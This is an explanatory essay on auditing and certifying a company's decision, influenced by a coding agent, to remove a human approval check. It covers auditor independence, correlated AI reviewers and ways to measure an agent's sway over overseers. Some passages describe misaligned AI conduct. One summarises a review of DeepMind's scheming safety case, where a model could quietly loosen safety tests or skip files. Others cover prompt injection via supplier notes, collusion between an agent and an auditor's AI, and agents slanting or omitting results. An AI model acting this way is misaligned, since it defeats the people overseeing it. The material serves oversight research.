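An auditor with no financial ties to a company may still need its help to do the audit. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers built new tests on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of them running the models. In all the cases studied, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, model access or funding were at most partly independent. This is partly by definition, because Adan and colleagues count evaluators as independent only if they can keep working without a provider's approval. That condition is still sensible for a certifier. If the company can cut off access to the agent whenever it likes, the certifier has a reason to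 avoid awkward findings, even if nobody mentions the possibility.

Using AI to carry out the audit creates a different problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that professional rules treat independence as a property of people and money and ignore the tools and records auditors use. An auditor's AI may share the audited system's blind spots, and the evidence often consists of logs that the system or its operator could have changed. Regulators have been slow to address this. A British government toolkit from September 2026 recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't specify whether they may use the same model. The UK's audit regulator found that the six largest audit firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality.

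### Three grades, with the lowest deciding

Ghanem and Al-Bander would replace a yes-or-no answer about independence with three grades from 0 to 3. The first covers who controls the auditor. The second covers what they call the substrate, meaning the components on which an AI system depends, such as its model, tools, safeguards and host. The third covers who could have altered the evidence. In simplified form:

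| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and audited system share | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, tools and host | The AI, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or host, with a different model version | The operator or provider, but not the AI |
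| 2 | An outside firm that the company hires and pays | At most a cloud host | The provider, but only by inventing records before signing them |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No trained component, and separate access to the data | Only someone who can break the secure hardware that made the records |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An auditor who runs the audited system's own model on its own reports gets 0, even if appointed by a regulator. If the company will not disclose which components it uses, the second grade can be no higher than 1.

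The software company's vote would also get 0, because the board relied on the agent's own account. If the company then hires an outside certifier who uses the agent's model to compare the summary with ordinary server logs, the three grades become 2, 0 and 1, so the result is still 0. If the certifier switches to another vendor's model and tools, the result rises to 1. It reaches 2 only if the logs are also signed and an outsider holds a record that would expose later changes.

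A high evidence grade shows that nobody has tampered with a record, but the record may still be incomplete. One company that applied the grades to its own archive found that its software had stopped reading at exactly its size limit for 74 web addresses. It could still have signed and sealed those partial copies. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out. For the board, that would mean listing the parts of the code the agent had not tested.

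The lowest grade decides, on the argument that someone who wants an undeserved pass only needs to exploit one weakness. This rule treats a 2 for money as roughly as strong as a 2 for evidence, which nobody has established. A single grade also leaves out a lot of information. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, some audits with grade 1 catch more faults in the worst case than one audit with grade 2. They recommend publishing all three numbers, and a certifier should do the same.

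### How many opinions a panel contains

Shared components matter because reviewers who make the same mistakes add little to each other. Suppose that each of n reviewers misses a fault with probability p, and that the misses of any two have correlation r. Counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, each reviewer's result has variance v = p(1 − p). The variance of the panel's average is

(1/n²) × [n·v + n(n − 1)·r·v] = (v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

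The first term in the square brackets on the left comes from the individual reviewers, and the second from the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one with another. A panel of m fully independent reviewers would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent reviewers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The n reviewers count as n independent reviewers when r = 0 and as one when r = 1. As the panel grows, m approaches 1/r, so if r is 0.5, a panel of any size counts as at most two independent reviewers. If the five board members' errors had a correlation of 0.5 because they all read the same summary, they would count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent members.

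Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine AI models from seven families. The models answered 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the first implies or contradicts the second. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

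9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 votes,

with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Adding more models with similar correlations could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model at 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel.

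Even when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time. Identical verdicts from several AI reviewers on an agent's summary may therefore be weaker evidence than a certifier would assume.

Kohli deliberately included many questions on which human annotators disagreed, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings that the models have in common. The panel also included older models such as GPT-4o, and judging sentences is different from auditing. The exact figure of two votes may therefore not apply to audits, but using models from different vendors clearly does not guarantee independence.

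A high effective number does not rule out influence either. An agent could make every board member more likely to miss every fault, which would raise p but might not raise r.

### A worked example with assumed numbers

To see what a second reviewer adds, let the audited agent miss a fault with probability p₁ and the auditor's AI miss it with probability p₂. If their misses have correlation r, then

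P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

If the agent and the auditor's AI each miss 10% of faults, the share that both miss is 1% if their misses are independent, 5.5% if the correlation between their misses, r, is 0.5, and 10% if they always miss the same faults. The auditor's AI can help only with faults the agent has missed. If both have the same miss rate, p, it catches a share of (1 − p)(1 − r) of those faults, which falls to zero as r approaches 1.

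Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to an agent that checks a company's purchases. It matches orders, invoices and delivery records, and it flags anything that does not fit. They consider four things that could go wrong: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note stops the agent from flagging a problem, someone submits a duplicate invoice with a different payee, an operator rewrites the log afterwards, or the agent secretly cooperates with the auditor's AI. They then compare three kinds of audit:

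| Audit | Three grades | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the agent certifies itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B: an internal team uses the same model family and ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| C: an outside firm uses other models, fixed rules and tamper-proof records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |

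Each percentage is the chance that the audit finds and reports a fault the agent missed. The 5.9% comes from two main assumptions. First, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the second AI's misses have the same cause as the agent's. Out of every 100 faults the agent missed, the second AI therefore misses 90 and catches nearly all of the other ten, for a catch rate of 9.9%. Second, they assume that an internal team reports only 60% of what it finds, and 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9%. For audit C, they assume that only 5% of misses share a cause, which gives a catch rate of 85.9%, and that an outside firm reports 90% of what it finds, which gives 77.3%.

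Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated all of these figures from inputs they chose, not from measurements. When they varied the two main assumptions over plausible ranges, the 5.9% figure ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. A less generous assumption about audit C lowered its figure from 77.3% to 45.8%. The zeros for audit B depend on a separate assumption that ordinary logs would keep no trace of those two problems. Ghanem and Al-Bander also did not credit the internal team with faults that its human members find themselves, and they ignored false alarms.

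Comparing financial independence with independence of tools is more useful than any single percentage. In the same model, an outside firm that uses the agent's own AI model family and tamper-evident records finds 8.9% of the hidden instructions, while an internal team with different AI models and tamper-proof records finds 51.6%. If the assumptions are even roughly right, an outside auditor's financial independence matters less than whether it uses different AI models and tamper-proof records.

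Adding more AI reviewers would not necessarily fix this. Ghanem and Al-Bander originally argued that no panel of reviewers from the same family could get below a certain rate of missed faults. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, showed that the correlation between pairs of reviewers cannot establish such a limit. With the same miss rate and the same correlation, the chance that nine reviewers all miss a fault could be 4.6% if every reviewer misses certain faults, or 0.9% if faults only vary in difficulty. A certifier would need to test at least three reviewers together to begin to tell these cases apart.

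### When an AI helps to build its own tests

An AI company can use its models to write the software that tests and monitors later models. In accounting terms, this is self-review. It comes up in an outside assessment of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. DeepMind's aimed to show that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims its developers had not intended.

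DeepMind's safety case relied partly on human oversight. It reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm from inside a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to do the same. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) objected that this premise was "asserted, not demonstrated". DeepMind had described the evidence for it as threat modelling and examples, but they found only a short analogy with human employees. They could not find out who the overseers were, how fast they could step in or what authority they had.

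The reviewers also offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth, because ordinary controls let a bad change through. Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case refutes the general claim. Both failures closely resemble what could go wrong if the software company drops its human check.

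Self-review makes weak oversight worse over time. According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind uses its models to help build and evaluate the systems meant to constrain them. A misaligned model could slightly loosen the pass mark in a safety test, or write a search rule that skips certain files. People checking the change might accept it because it is small, and a later model would then only have to pass a weaker test. The reviewers rated this kind of sabotage as low to moderately plausible, but increasingly so. They thought it highly plausible that, without strong controls, people would hand over more of the work to a well-behaved AI until they no longer understood the work well enough to notice a mistake.

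The assessment found gaps in the argument of DeepMind's safety case but did not show that DeepMind's oversight had failed. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months, with little contact with DeepMind, and they set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy. They were unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case for a real decision or published it as research. DeepMind had itself listed several of the same weaknesses, including that oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of people.

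At the software company, the certifier should find out who wrote the tests. If the agent wrote or recently edited some of them, its good results on those tests are partly a self-assessment. The certifier could look up each test's author in the code's history and recalculate the failure rate using only tests that people wrote. An outside engineer could also plant known faults in the code and see whether the agent's tests detect them.

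### Safeguards proposed for frontier auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed in January a system of outside audits for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Their independence rules borrow heavily from finance:

- Lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit discloses theirs.
- No audit firm depends heavily on one client, or mixes auditing with consulting.
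- People who move between AI companies and audit firms observe a cooling-off period.
- Public registers list auditors' conflicts of interest, and standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- An auditor's pay does not depend on the result.

Brundage and colleagues do not think a company's internal audit team is independent enough to reassure outsiders. They also doubt that a fixed fee solves the payment problem, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. The Gujarat results support that doubt. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that Sarbanes-Oxley created to inspect accounting firms. This body could have a second auditor repeat some audits, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

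Some of these rules would be hard to follow in such a small industry. In other professions, concern often begins when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An audit firm that worked only for leading AI developers would need at least seven equally large clients to stay under 15%, and there may not be that many leading developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold might have to be higher. They would also let people who recently left an AI company help with narrow technical tasks, as long as they do not lead the audit. Many of the paper's contributors have a professional interest in the proposed system because they work for organisations that assess AI systems or promote such assessments. That is no reason to reject the rules, which would mostly constrain people like them.

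Auditors would also choose their own methods instead of checking whatever the company suggests. *Outsider Oversight* criticises an audit of Pymetrics, which sold AI software for screening job applicants, because the auditors compromised their independence by letting the company help frame their questions. A certifier should likewise be careful about letting the software company, or its agent, decide which parts of the vote to examine.

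Some company records are too sensitive to share, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse them for the auditor. This could bring back the problem that the other proposals try to solve, because an auditor who relied on such a summary would be in nearly the same position as the board. The auditor would at least need to know which model wrote the summary and to have a person check a random sample of the originals on the company's premises.

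## Arranging the decision so that it can be certified

A certifier who arrives after the vote has to work with whatever records happen to exist. If the software company plans for certification, it can keep some of the agent's influence out of the decision and preserve evidence of the rest. For the vote on dropping the human check, the schedule might look like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
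| 2 November | The company fixes the approval criteria and then chooses the members |
| 3–10 November | An outside engineer prepares the neutral file |
| 11 November | Each member reads the file and records a first view |
| 12–18 November | Members read the agent's account and the best case on each side, and question the agent through a logged channel |
| 19 November | Members have no contact with the agent |
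| 20 November | Members vote separately, discuss the result and vote again |

This might take two weeks of an engineer's time and a day or two from each member. That seems reasonable for a decision that permanently removes a check, but nobody could do it for every command an agent wants to run. The company could instead take the same care once, when it sets the rule for which commands need a person's approval.

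### Fix the criteria before the results exist

The criteria should define a serious failure and specify how to calculate the failure rate. The agent in Anthropic's trial influenced recommendations mostly through choices like these, and making them before any results exist prevents this kind of influence.

The main drawback of setting criteria early is that they can miss something. Tests might show that the agent's changes rarely crash anything but sometimes expose customers' data, and a board required to decide by the number of crashes would have to approve. Board members therefore need a way to amend the criteria, and they should record who proposed each change, why, and whether that person had seen the results. A certifier should worry most about an amendment that the agent suggested after the results came in. Setting criteria early also fails if the agent drafts the original criteria,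 which could easily happen in a company where people routinely use it to draft documents.

### Choose members who depend little on the agent

Regular users of the agent tend to trust it, and some would find their own jobs harder without it. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to oversee an agent less as they grew more confident in it. The drawback of using newcomers instead, as with rotating auditors, is that they know less.

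Being good with technology does not seem to protect people. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the correct mark, which was either 8 or 2. A randomly assigned label attributed the suggested mark to a colleague or to an AI grader. Teachers then gave their own mark.

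When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague. Their marks were off by an average of 1.58 points with the AI label and 1.38 with the colleague label. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the error by 22% after adjusting for differences between teachers, while the raw averages differ by about 14%. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

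The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree or rated themselves highly on technology, and little or no effect among the others. These group differences are less certain than the overall effect, but a company that filled its board with early adopters might be choosing the people most inclined to defer. Humanities teachers, whose marking leaves more room for judgement, also seemed more deferential than science teachers, which is another reason to make approval criteria precise.

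### Why hiding the author is a bad idea

The teacher experiment gives only weak support for hiding AI authorship from reviewers, even if an AI label makes experts less willing to correct a mistake. The experiment compared two labels and did not test having no label. The label also had no clear effect when the mark was generous, which is the case that resembles an agent's summary making its changes look safer than they are. The harsh mark is closer to an agent wrongly reporting that somebody else's code is defective.

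Hiding the author also prevents members from allowing for how the agent selected the results in its summary, a drawback the experiment did not measure. The company would then be hiding the agent's influence in the sense that Susser and colleagues associate with manipulation. The company should name the author of every document and withhold only the agent's recommendation until members have recorded a first view.

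It could also tell members plainly that the agent makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of participants who received a warning later said they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who did not. A warning takes little effort to add, but it can't replace the other steps, because warnings failed to protect people in the autocomplete experiments.

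### Prepare the neutral file by a separate route

The neutral file gives members evidence to judge before they read the agent's account. Its author should work from the raw logs and run some tests that the agent did not choose. Agents make consequential choices during long tasks without pointing them out to the user, so an engineer who starts from the agent's summary is unlikely to find them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for monitoring tools that try to find such choices.

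The file can be simple. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared ways of presenting an agent's requests to the people who approve them. Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers the evidence at all. Spelling out its implications was associated with a further fall and with faster decisions, but the size of that extra benefit is very uncertain. Reviewers who saw the implications also approved slightly fewer harmless requests than those who saw only the log, so whoever writes a neutral file can make a board too cautious.

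Whoever writes it, a confident but wrong summary could produce the same uncritical trust as the agent's own account. The paper therefore recommends that every claim link to evidence reviewers can inspect and that every gap be marked. In the board's file, a line reading "payment code: no tests run" would be more useful than a paragraph on the agent's overall record. The separate route fails if the engineer, short of time, asks the same agent to condense the logs.

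Members should read this file first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate Amazon products after reading an AI summary and a set of customer reviews, in random order. The AI summary moved attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it first, and by about 0.4 points when they read it after the reviews. The reviews had much the same effect in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had moved them. The result may not carry over from choosing a dog leash for an imaginary friend to approving a coding agent, but putting the documents in the right order takes no extra work.

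### Record a first view before the agent's account

After reading the neutral file, each member would write down how likely the proposal is to be safe, how they would vote today, and why. A non-voting secretary would seal these notes. The usual reason for judging first is that people who have committed to an answer will examine the AI's advice more critically, but the evidence for this is mixed.

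*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) supports this idea. In its experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. They either decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

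When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with designs that showed its advice immediately and 48% with designs meant to make them think. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the immediate designs and 27% with the thinking designs, compared with 49% for people working without AI on the same meals. The three thinking designs did not differ significantly, so the result is not specific to having people judge first. People gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company may come under pressure to drop a step that its staff dislike.

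Later results are mixed. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who judged first were less susceptible to bad advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second, not a significant difference. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs of this general kind failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own estimate still gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own, whether or not the AI's was better.

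The most discouraging result comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 13 November 2026), in which 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. More than a third of the participants were students. All of them learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its actual accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and zero in the last.

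Judging first brought no overall benefit. In the last block, the group that judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% range of about −2 to 27 points for that 13-point gap, so judging first may not have made things worse, but it is unlikely to have helped much in that block. The last block also paired each sound with the wrong image as an extra warning sign, so it is hard to say what people were reacting to. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, though 37.5% said they had noticed changes in the system when asked directly.

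One possible reason, which Schlicker and colleagues treat as tentative, is that the physicians' first answers were only a bare "normal" or "abnormal", which is easy to abandon when a system with a reported accuracy of 96% disagrees. Across the blocks, their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, although their accuracy did not fall. If this explanation is right, board members should record their reasons as well as their vote, and should not see the agent's reported accuracy until they have done so.

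The study also gives another reason to record first views. In the group that judged first, unaided accuracy stayed steady while final answers got worse, so the researchers could see that the AI was pulling people away from correct judgements. They had no such evidence for individuals in the other group. A certifier should therefore want the sealed notes even if writing them doesn't protect the vote.

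Notes recording a member's first judgment lose their value if the member has already seen the agent's account. Writing them can also do harm, because people may cling to a first answer even when later advice is good. Keeping the notes private and non-binding should help, as should asking each member what evidence would change their mind.

### Present the best case on both sides

Members may prefer to check the agent's claims themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, a paper from the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, tested how well this works. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI.

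After the research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. The research helped somewhat, because they moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. But they ended up correct about 74% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Half the participants also received AI-written guidance on what to look into, but it did not improve their accuracy. Specialists judged that only 39% of the suggested lines of research would help a non-expert find the model's mistakes.

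The model was old and the participants were not experts, so engineers reading logs in their own field would probably do better. Even so, a member who looks for support for the agent's summary will usually find some, so somebody should have the job of looking for evidence against it. The company could give one engineer access to the logs and a few days to write the best case for keeping the human check, and ask another to write the best case for dropping it.

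There is little direct evidence that appointing an opponent improves decisions. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants AI-written arguments for both answers before they talked to a model. Those participants got 73% right, compared with 69% for participants who saw no such arguments and 75% for the model alone. This was a modest test of the idea, because each side got only one short argument, written by a weak model. The stronger reason to appoint an opponent is that the board, unlike voters in a union election, would otherwise hear only one side.

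Two cases of equal length can make lopsided evidence look balanced, so each engineer should say which of the other's claims they accept. The engineer arguing against the change must also be free to write a strong case, which is unlikely if their manager has already announced the change.

### Limit contact and keep an exposure record

From the day someone proposes the change, the company would keep an exposure record, a log of everything from the agent that reaches a member, directly or through other people. Questions to the agent would go through one written channel that all five members can read, so that it cannot give each of them a different answer in private. A few lines of the record might look like this:

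| Date | Member | What reached them | Route | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | B | The agent's claim that its payment code had never failed | An engineer repeated it at lunch | B's own note |
| 12 November | All | Four-page summary, second version | Sent by the secretary | Automatic, with copy |
| 13 November | D | Eleven answers about the retiring servers | Question channel | Automatic, with transcript |
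| 16 November | A | Suggested fixes for unrelated code | Ordinary work | Automatic, count only |
| 17 November | All | Correction: the summary had left out two failed runs | Sent by the secretary | Automatic, with copy |

The lunch conversation is the most important entry. Member B heard the claim a week before recording a first view, so the certifier cannot treat that view as free of the agent's influence. The claim may also be literally true, because the agent never tested the payment code. The conversation is on the record only because B was honest about it. A certifier should assume that similar remarks went unrecorded, since the company can log everything its own software does but not everything colleagues say to each other.

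An exposure record shows what reached a member, but it does not measure the effect. A long transcript does not necessarily mean careful scrutiny. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that people who answered factual questions correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Hard questions probably produce both more messages and more mistakes. But a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

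Mitchell and colleagues also point out that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Members who fear this will write fewer notes like B's. The company could reduce the problem by sending the record straight to the certifier and agreeing when to delete it.

### Hold a quiet period, then vote before talking

The day without contact on 19 November is modeled on the 24-hour rule for union elections. It gives members time to reread the neutral file and sets a point at which the exposure record closes. There is almost no evidence that it changes votes. The nearest test is the 30-second wait in Buçinca's experiment, which worked about as well as the other two designs but is hardly comparable to a day. A day's delay does little harm unless a fault turns up, in which case the secretary should send the facts to everyone at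 once and postpone the vote if members need time to absorb them.

On 20 November, members would hand in signed votes before anyone speaks. This stops the first confident speaker from swaying the others, and it shows the certifier whether members were already unanimous before the discussion. Members would then talk and vote again. The second vote should decide the matter, because one member may have noticed something the rest missed. The first vote serves as evidence, and anyone who changes sides should write down why.

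Voting separately does not undo the effect of reading the same summary. A very small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) shows how a shared account might narrow the range of opinion. Four people who rated a conference paper from the same AI-written critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four ratings in each group, the difference in spread could easily be chance.

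### Influence that builds up over months

None of these steps does much about changes that began before November. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An engineer who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice doing that work and so becomes worse at judging it. Months without an obvious failure also make checking seem unnecessary. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does on its own, the less prepared its operators are for the rare times they have to step in.

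Training could also weaken review over time, even if nobody intends it. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the system did well. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training on those approvals would produce more such summaries, and reviewers would then scrutinise even less. A certifier can ask the developer whether and how the company's approvals are used to train the agent.

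In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility. Much of their evidence on lost skills comes from other kinds of automation, early studies and users' own reports. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and the person is expected to authorise them. People may still adapt to some extent, but without a baseline a company could not tell whether its reviewers were adapting or getting worse.

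The company could have members review a batch of code changes without the agent every few months and keep the scores. The exercise would also give them practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a comparable aviation rule that requires US airline pilots to have recent flying experience. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Reviewers may simply have become quicker, however, so planted flaws would be a better test. Rotating members limits how much any one of them comes to trust the agent, but it does not help if everyone in the company has stopped reading code.

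If the board votes to drop the check, then within a year or two the company may have few people able to judge whether that was a mistake. The board could make its approval conditional on a few engineers continuing to review a random sample of changes by hand, without the agent's help.

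## Measuring how far the AI moved the decision

Because the board votes only once, a certifier can quantify the agent's influence only by comparing votes, mostly on other decisions. Two of the tests below vary what overseers read and compare their choices. A third plants known faults in the material and counts how many the overseers catch. The last uses overseers' mistakes to work out whether they have become worse at recognising danger or just less inclined to object to it.

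### Random leans

An adviser's lean is the option it favours. In this test, a coin flip sets the agent's lean on each choice between two options, A and B. Let p₁ be the share of overseers who choose A when the agent favours A, and p₂ the share who choose A when it favours B. The effect of the lean is p₁ − p₂. If both leans come up equally often, the rate at which overseers agree with the agent is

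a = ½ × [p₁ + (1 − p₂)], and therefore p₁ − p₂ = 2a − 1.

In Anthropic's trial, 86% agreement gives an effect of 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points. The formula works even if people are easier to move in one direction than the other. If 95% choose A when the agent favours A and 23% choose A when it favours B, agreement is (95 + 77) / 2 = 86% and the effect is 95 − 23 = 72 points. But the formula only works if the agent favours each option equally often. If it always favoured A and 86% of people chose A, the formula would give 72 points even if all of them would have chosen A anyway.

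The test doesn't require a right answer, and it can detect large effects from few choices. If the certifier accepts a 5% risk of a false positive and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, about 15 choices are enough for a 72-point effect, while a 20-point effect requires nearly 200.

However, the result compares two opposed agents, and the company has only one. KIberblick reports that Anthropic's agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no assigned lean. To know how far such an agent moves people, a certifier has to know what they would choose without it. If half the analysts would choose A unaided and 86% do so with an agent that favours A, the agent has moved them by 36 points. If 80% would choose A unaided, it has moved them by only 6 points, and an agent that favoured B would account for the other 66 points of the difference between the two agents. Assigning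 leans at random therefore measures how far people can be moved, which may be much further than the real agent moves them.

Randomising the agent's advice also doesn't measure the effect of what the agent does before it advises anyone. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing assigned beliefs analysed the same data and often reached opposite conclusions. After exploring the data, they tended to select final analyses that fitted those beliefs. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found bias at a later stage, when the agent turned its estimates into verdicts. A prompt that asked for confirmation raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts supporting a hypothesis from 10% to 90%, while its estimates hardly changed. The agent had left out the rule that was supposed to turn estimates into verdicts.

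A certifier can check for both problems without involving overseers by running the agent many times on the same code with opposite instructions. If the failure rates differ between the two sets of runs, the agent is selecting tests or methods. If only the conclusions differ, the agent is slanting its report of the results.

### Leans in live decisions

Using random leans in a real vote is hard to justify. A certificate is meant to rule out influence such as an agent secretly instructed to favour approval, so a certifier who tried this on the vote to drop the human check would compromise the approval while measuring it. The coin flip would also have the agent favour the more dangerous option half the time.

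Debriefing people afterwards may repair their beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The model moved average belief substantially in both directions, and later corrections reversed the increases. But a correction cannot undo faulty code that has already reached customers, so any debriefing has to happen before anyone acts on the decision. Instructing the model to give only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. That instruction offers less protection when both options are defensible, as they were in Anthropic's trial.

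Consent is also a problem. Improve the News' *Reddit Threatens Legal Action Over Secret AI Bot Experiment* summarises the dispute over a study that secretly tested AI persuasion on Reddit users. Defenders argued that people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them. Critics replied that the deception damaged trust in a forum where people debate sincerely.

The company could avoid most of this conflict by asking members to agree, well in advance, to occasional practice cases in which the agent is assigned an option to favor, without telling them which cases these are. The certifier would use old proposals, or choices where either option is acceptable. Members might become more careful in general, and the test would then understate the agent's usual influence.

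### A second panel with the neutral file

A certifier can study the company's real agent more directly by recruiting comparable engineers and randomly giving each one either the agent's account or the neutral file. Each engineer votes alone, and the difference between the two groups' approval rates estimates the influence of the agent's account.

The main obstacle is the number of people required. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two approval rates and p̄ their average. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

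n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference, called the test's power, at 80%. For a fall from 80% approval with the agent's account to 60% with the neutral file,

n = (1.270 + 0.532)² / 0.2² ≈ 81.2,

so the certifier needs about 82 people per group, or 164 in all. Smaller effects cost much more, and a fall from 80% to 70% takes 294 per group.

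Like random leans, the panel can be used without knowing the right answer. But unlike the board, its members have not spent months working with the agent and will not have to live with the result. They may be harder to sway, or they may take less care. The comparison also depends on one engineer's idea of a neutral file. Using two or three files by different authors would show how much the choice of author matters.

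### Getting enough data from five people

A board of five is too small to replace a group of 82 people. If all five members approved after reading the agent's account, and five outside engineers read the neutral file instead, the difference would be statistically significant only if at most one engineer approved. If the true approval rates were 80% and 60%, a comparison this small would detect the difference about 3% of the time.

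Comparing members with their own sealed first views is not enough either. Suppose all five wanted to refuse after reading the neutral file, then approved after reading the agent's account. If chance switches were equally likely in either direction, all five would switch the same way 2 × (½)⁵ ≈ 6% of the time, which is just above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

The members can supply more data by judging smaller cases. If each of them reads 33 old proposals, they produce 165 judgements, about as many as the large panel. At half an hour per proposal, the reading takes each member about two working days. For each proposal, the certifier randomly decides which members see the agent's account and which see the neutral file. The result describes these five people, which is what the certifier wants, but repeated judgements by the same person are weaker evidence about engineers in general.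 Members may take old proposals less seriously than a vote that removes a permanent check.

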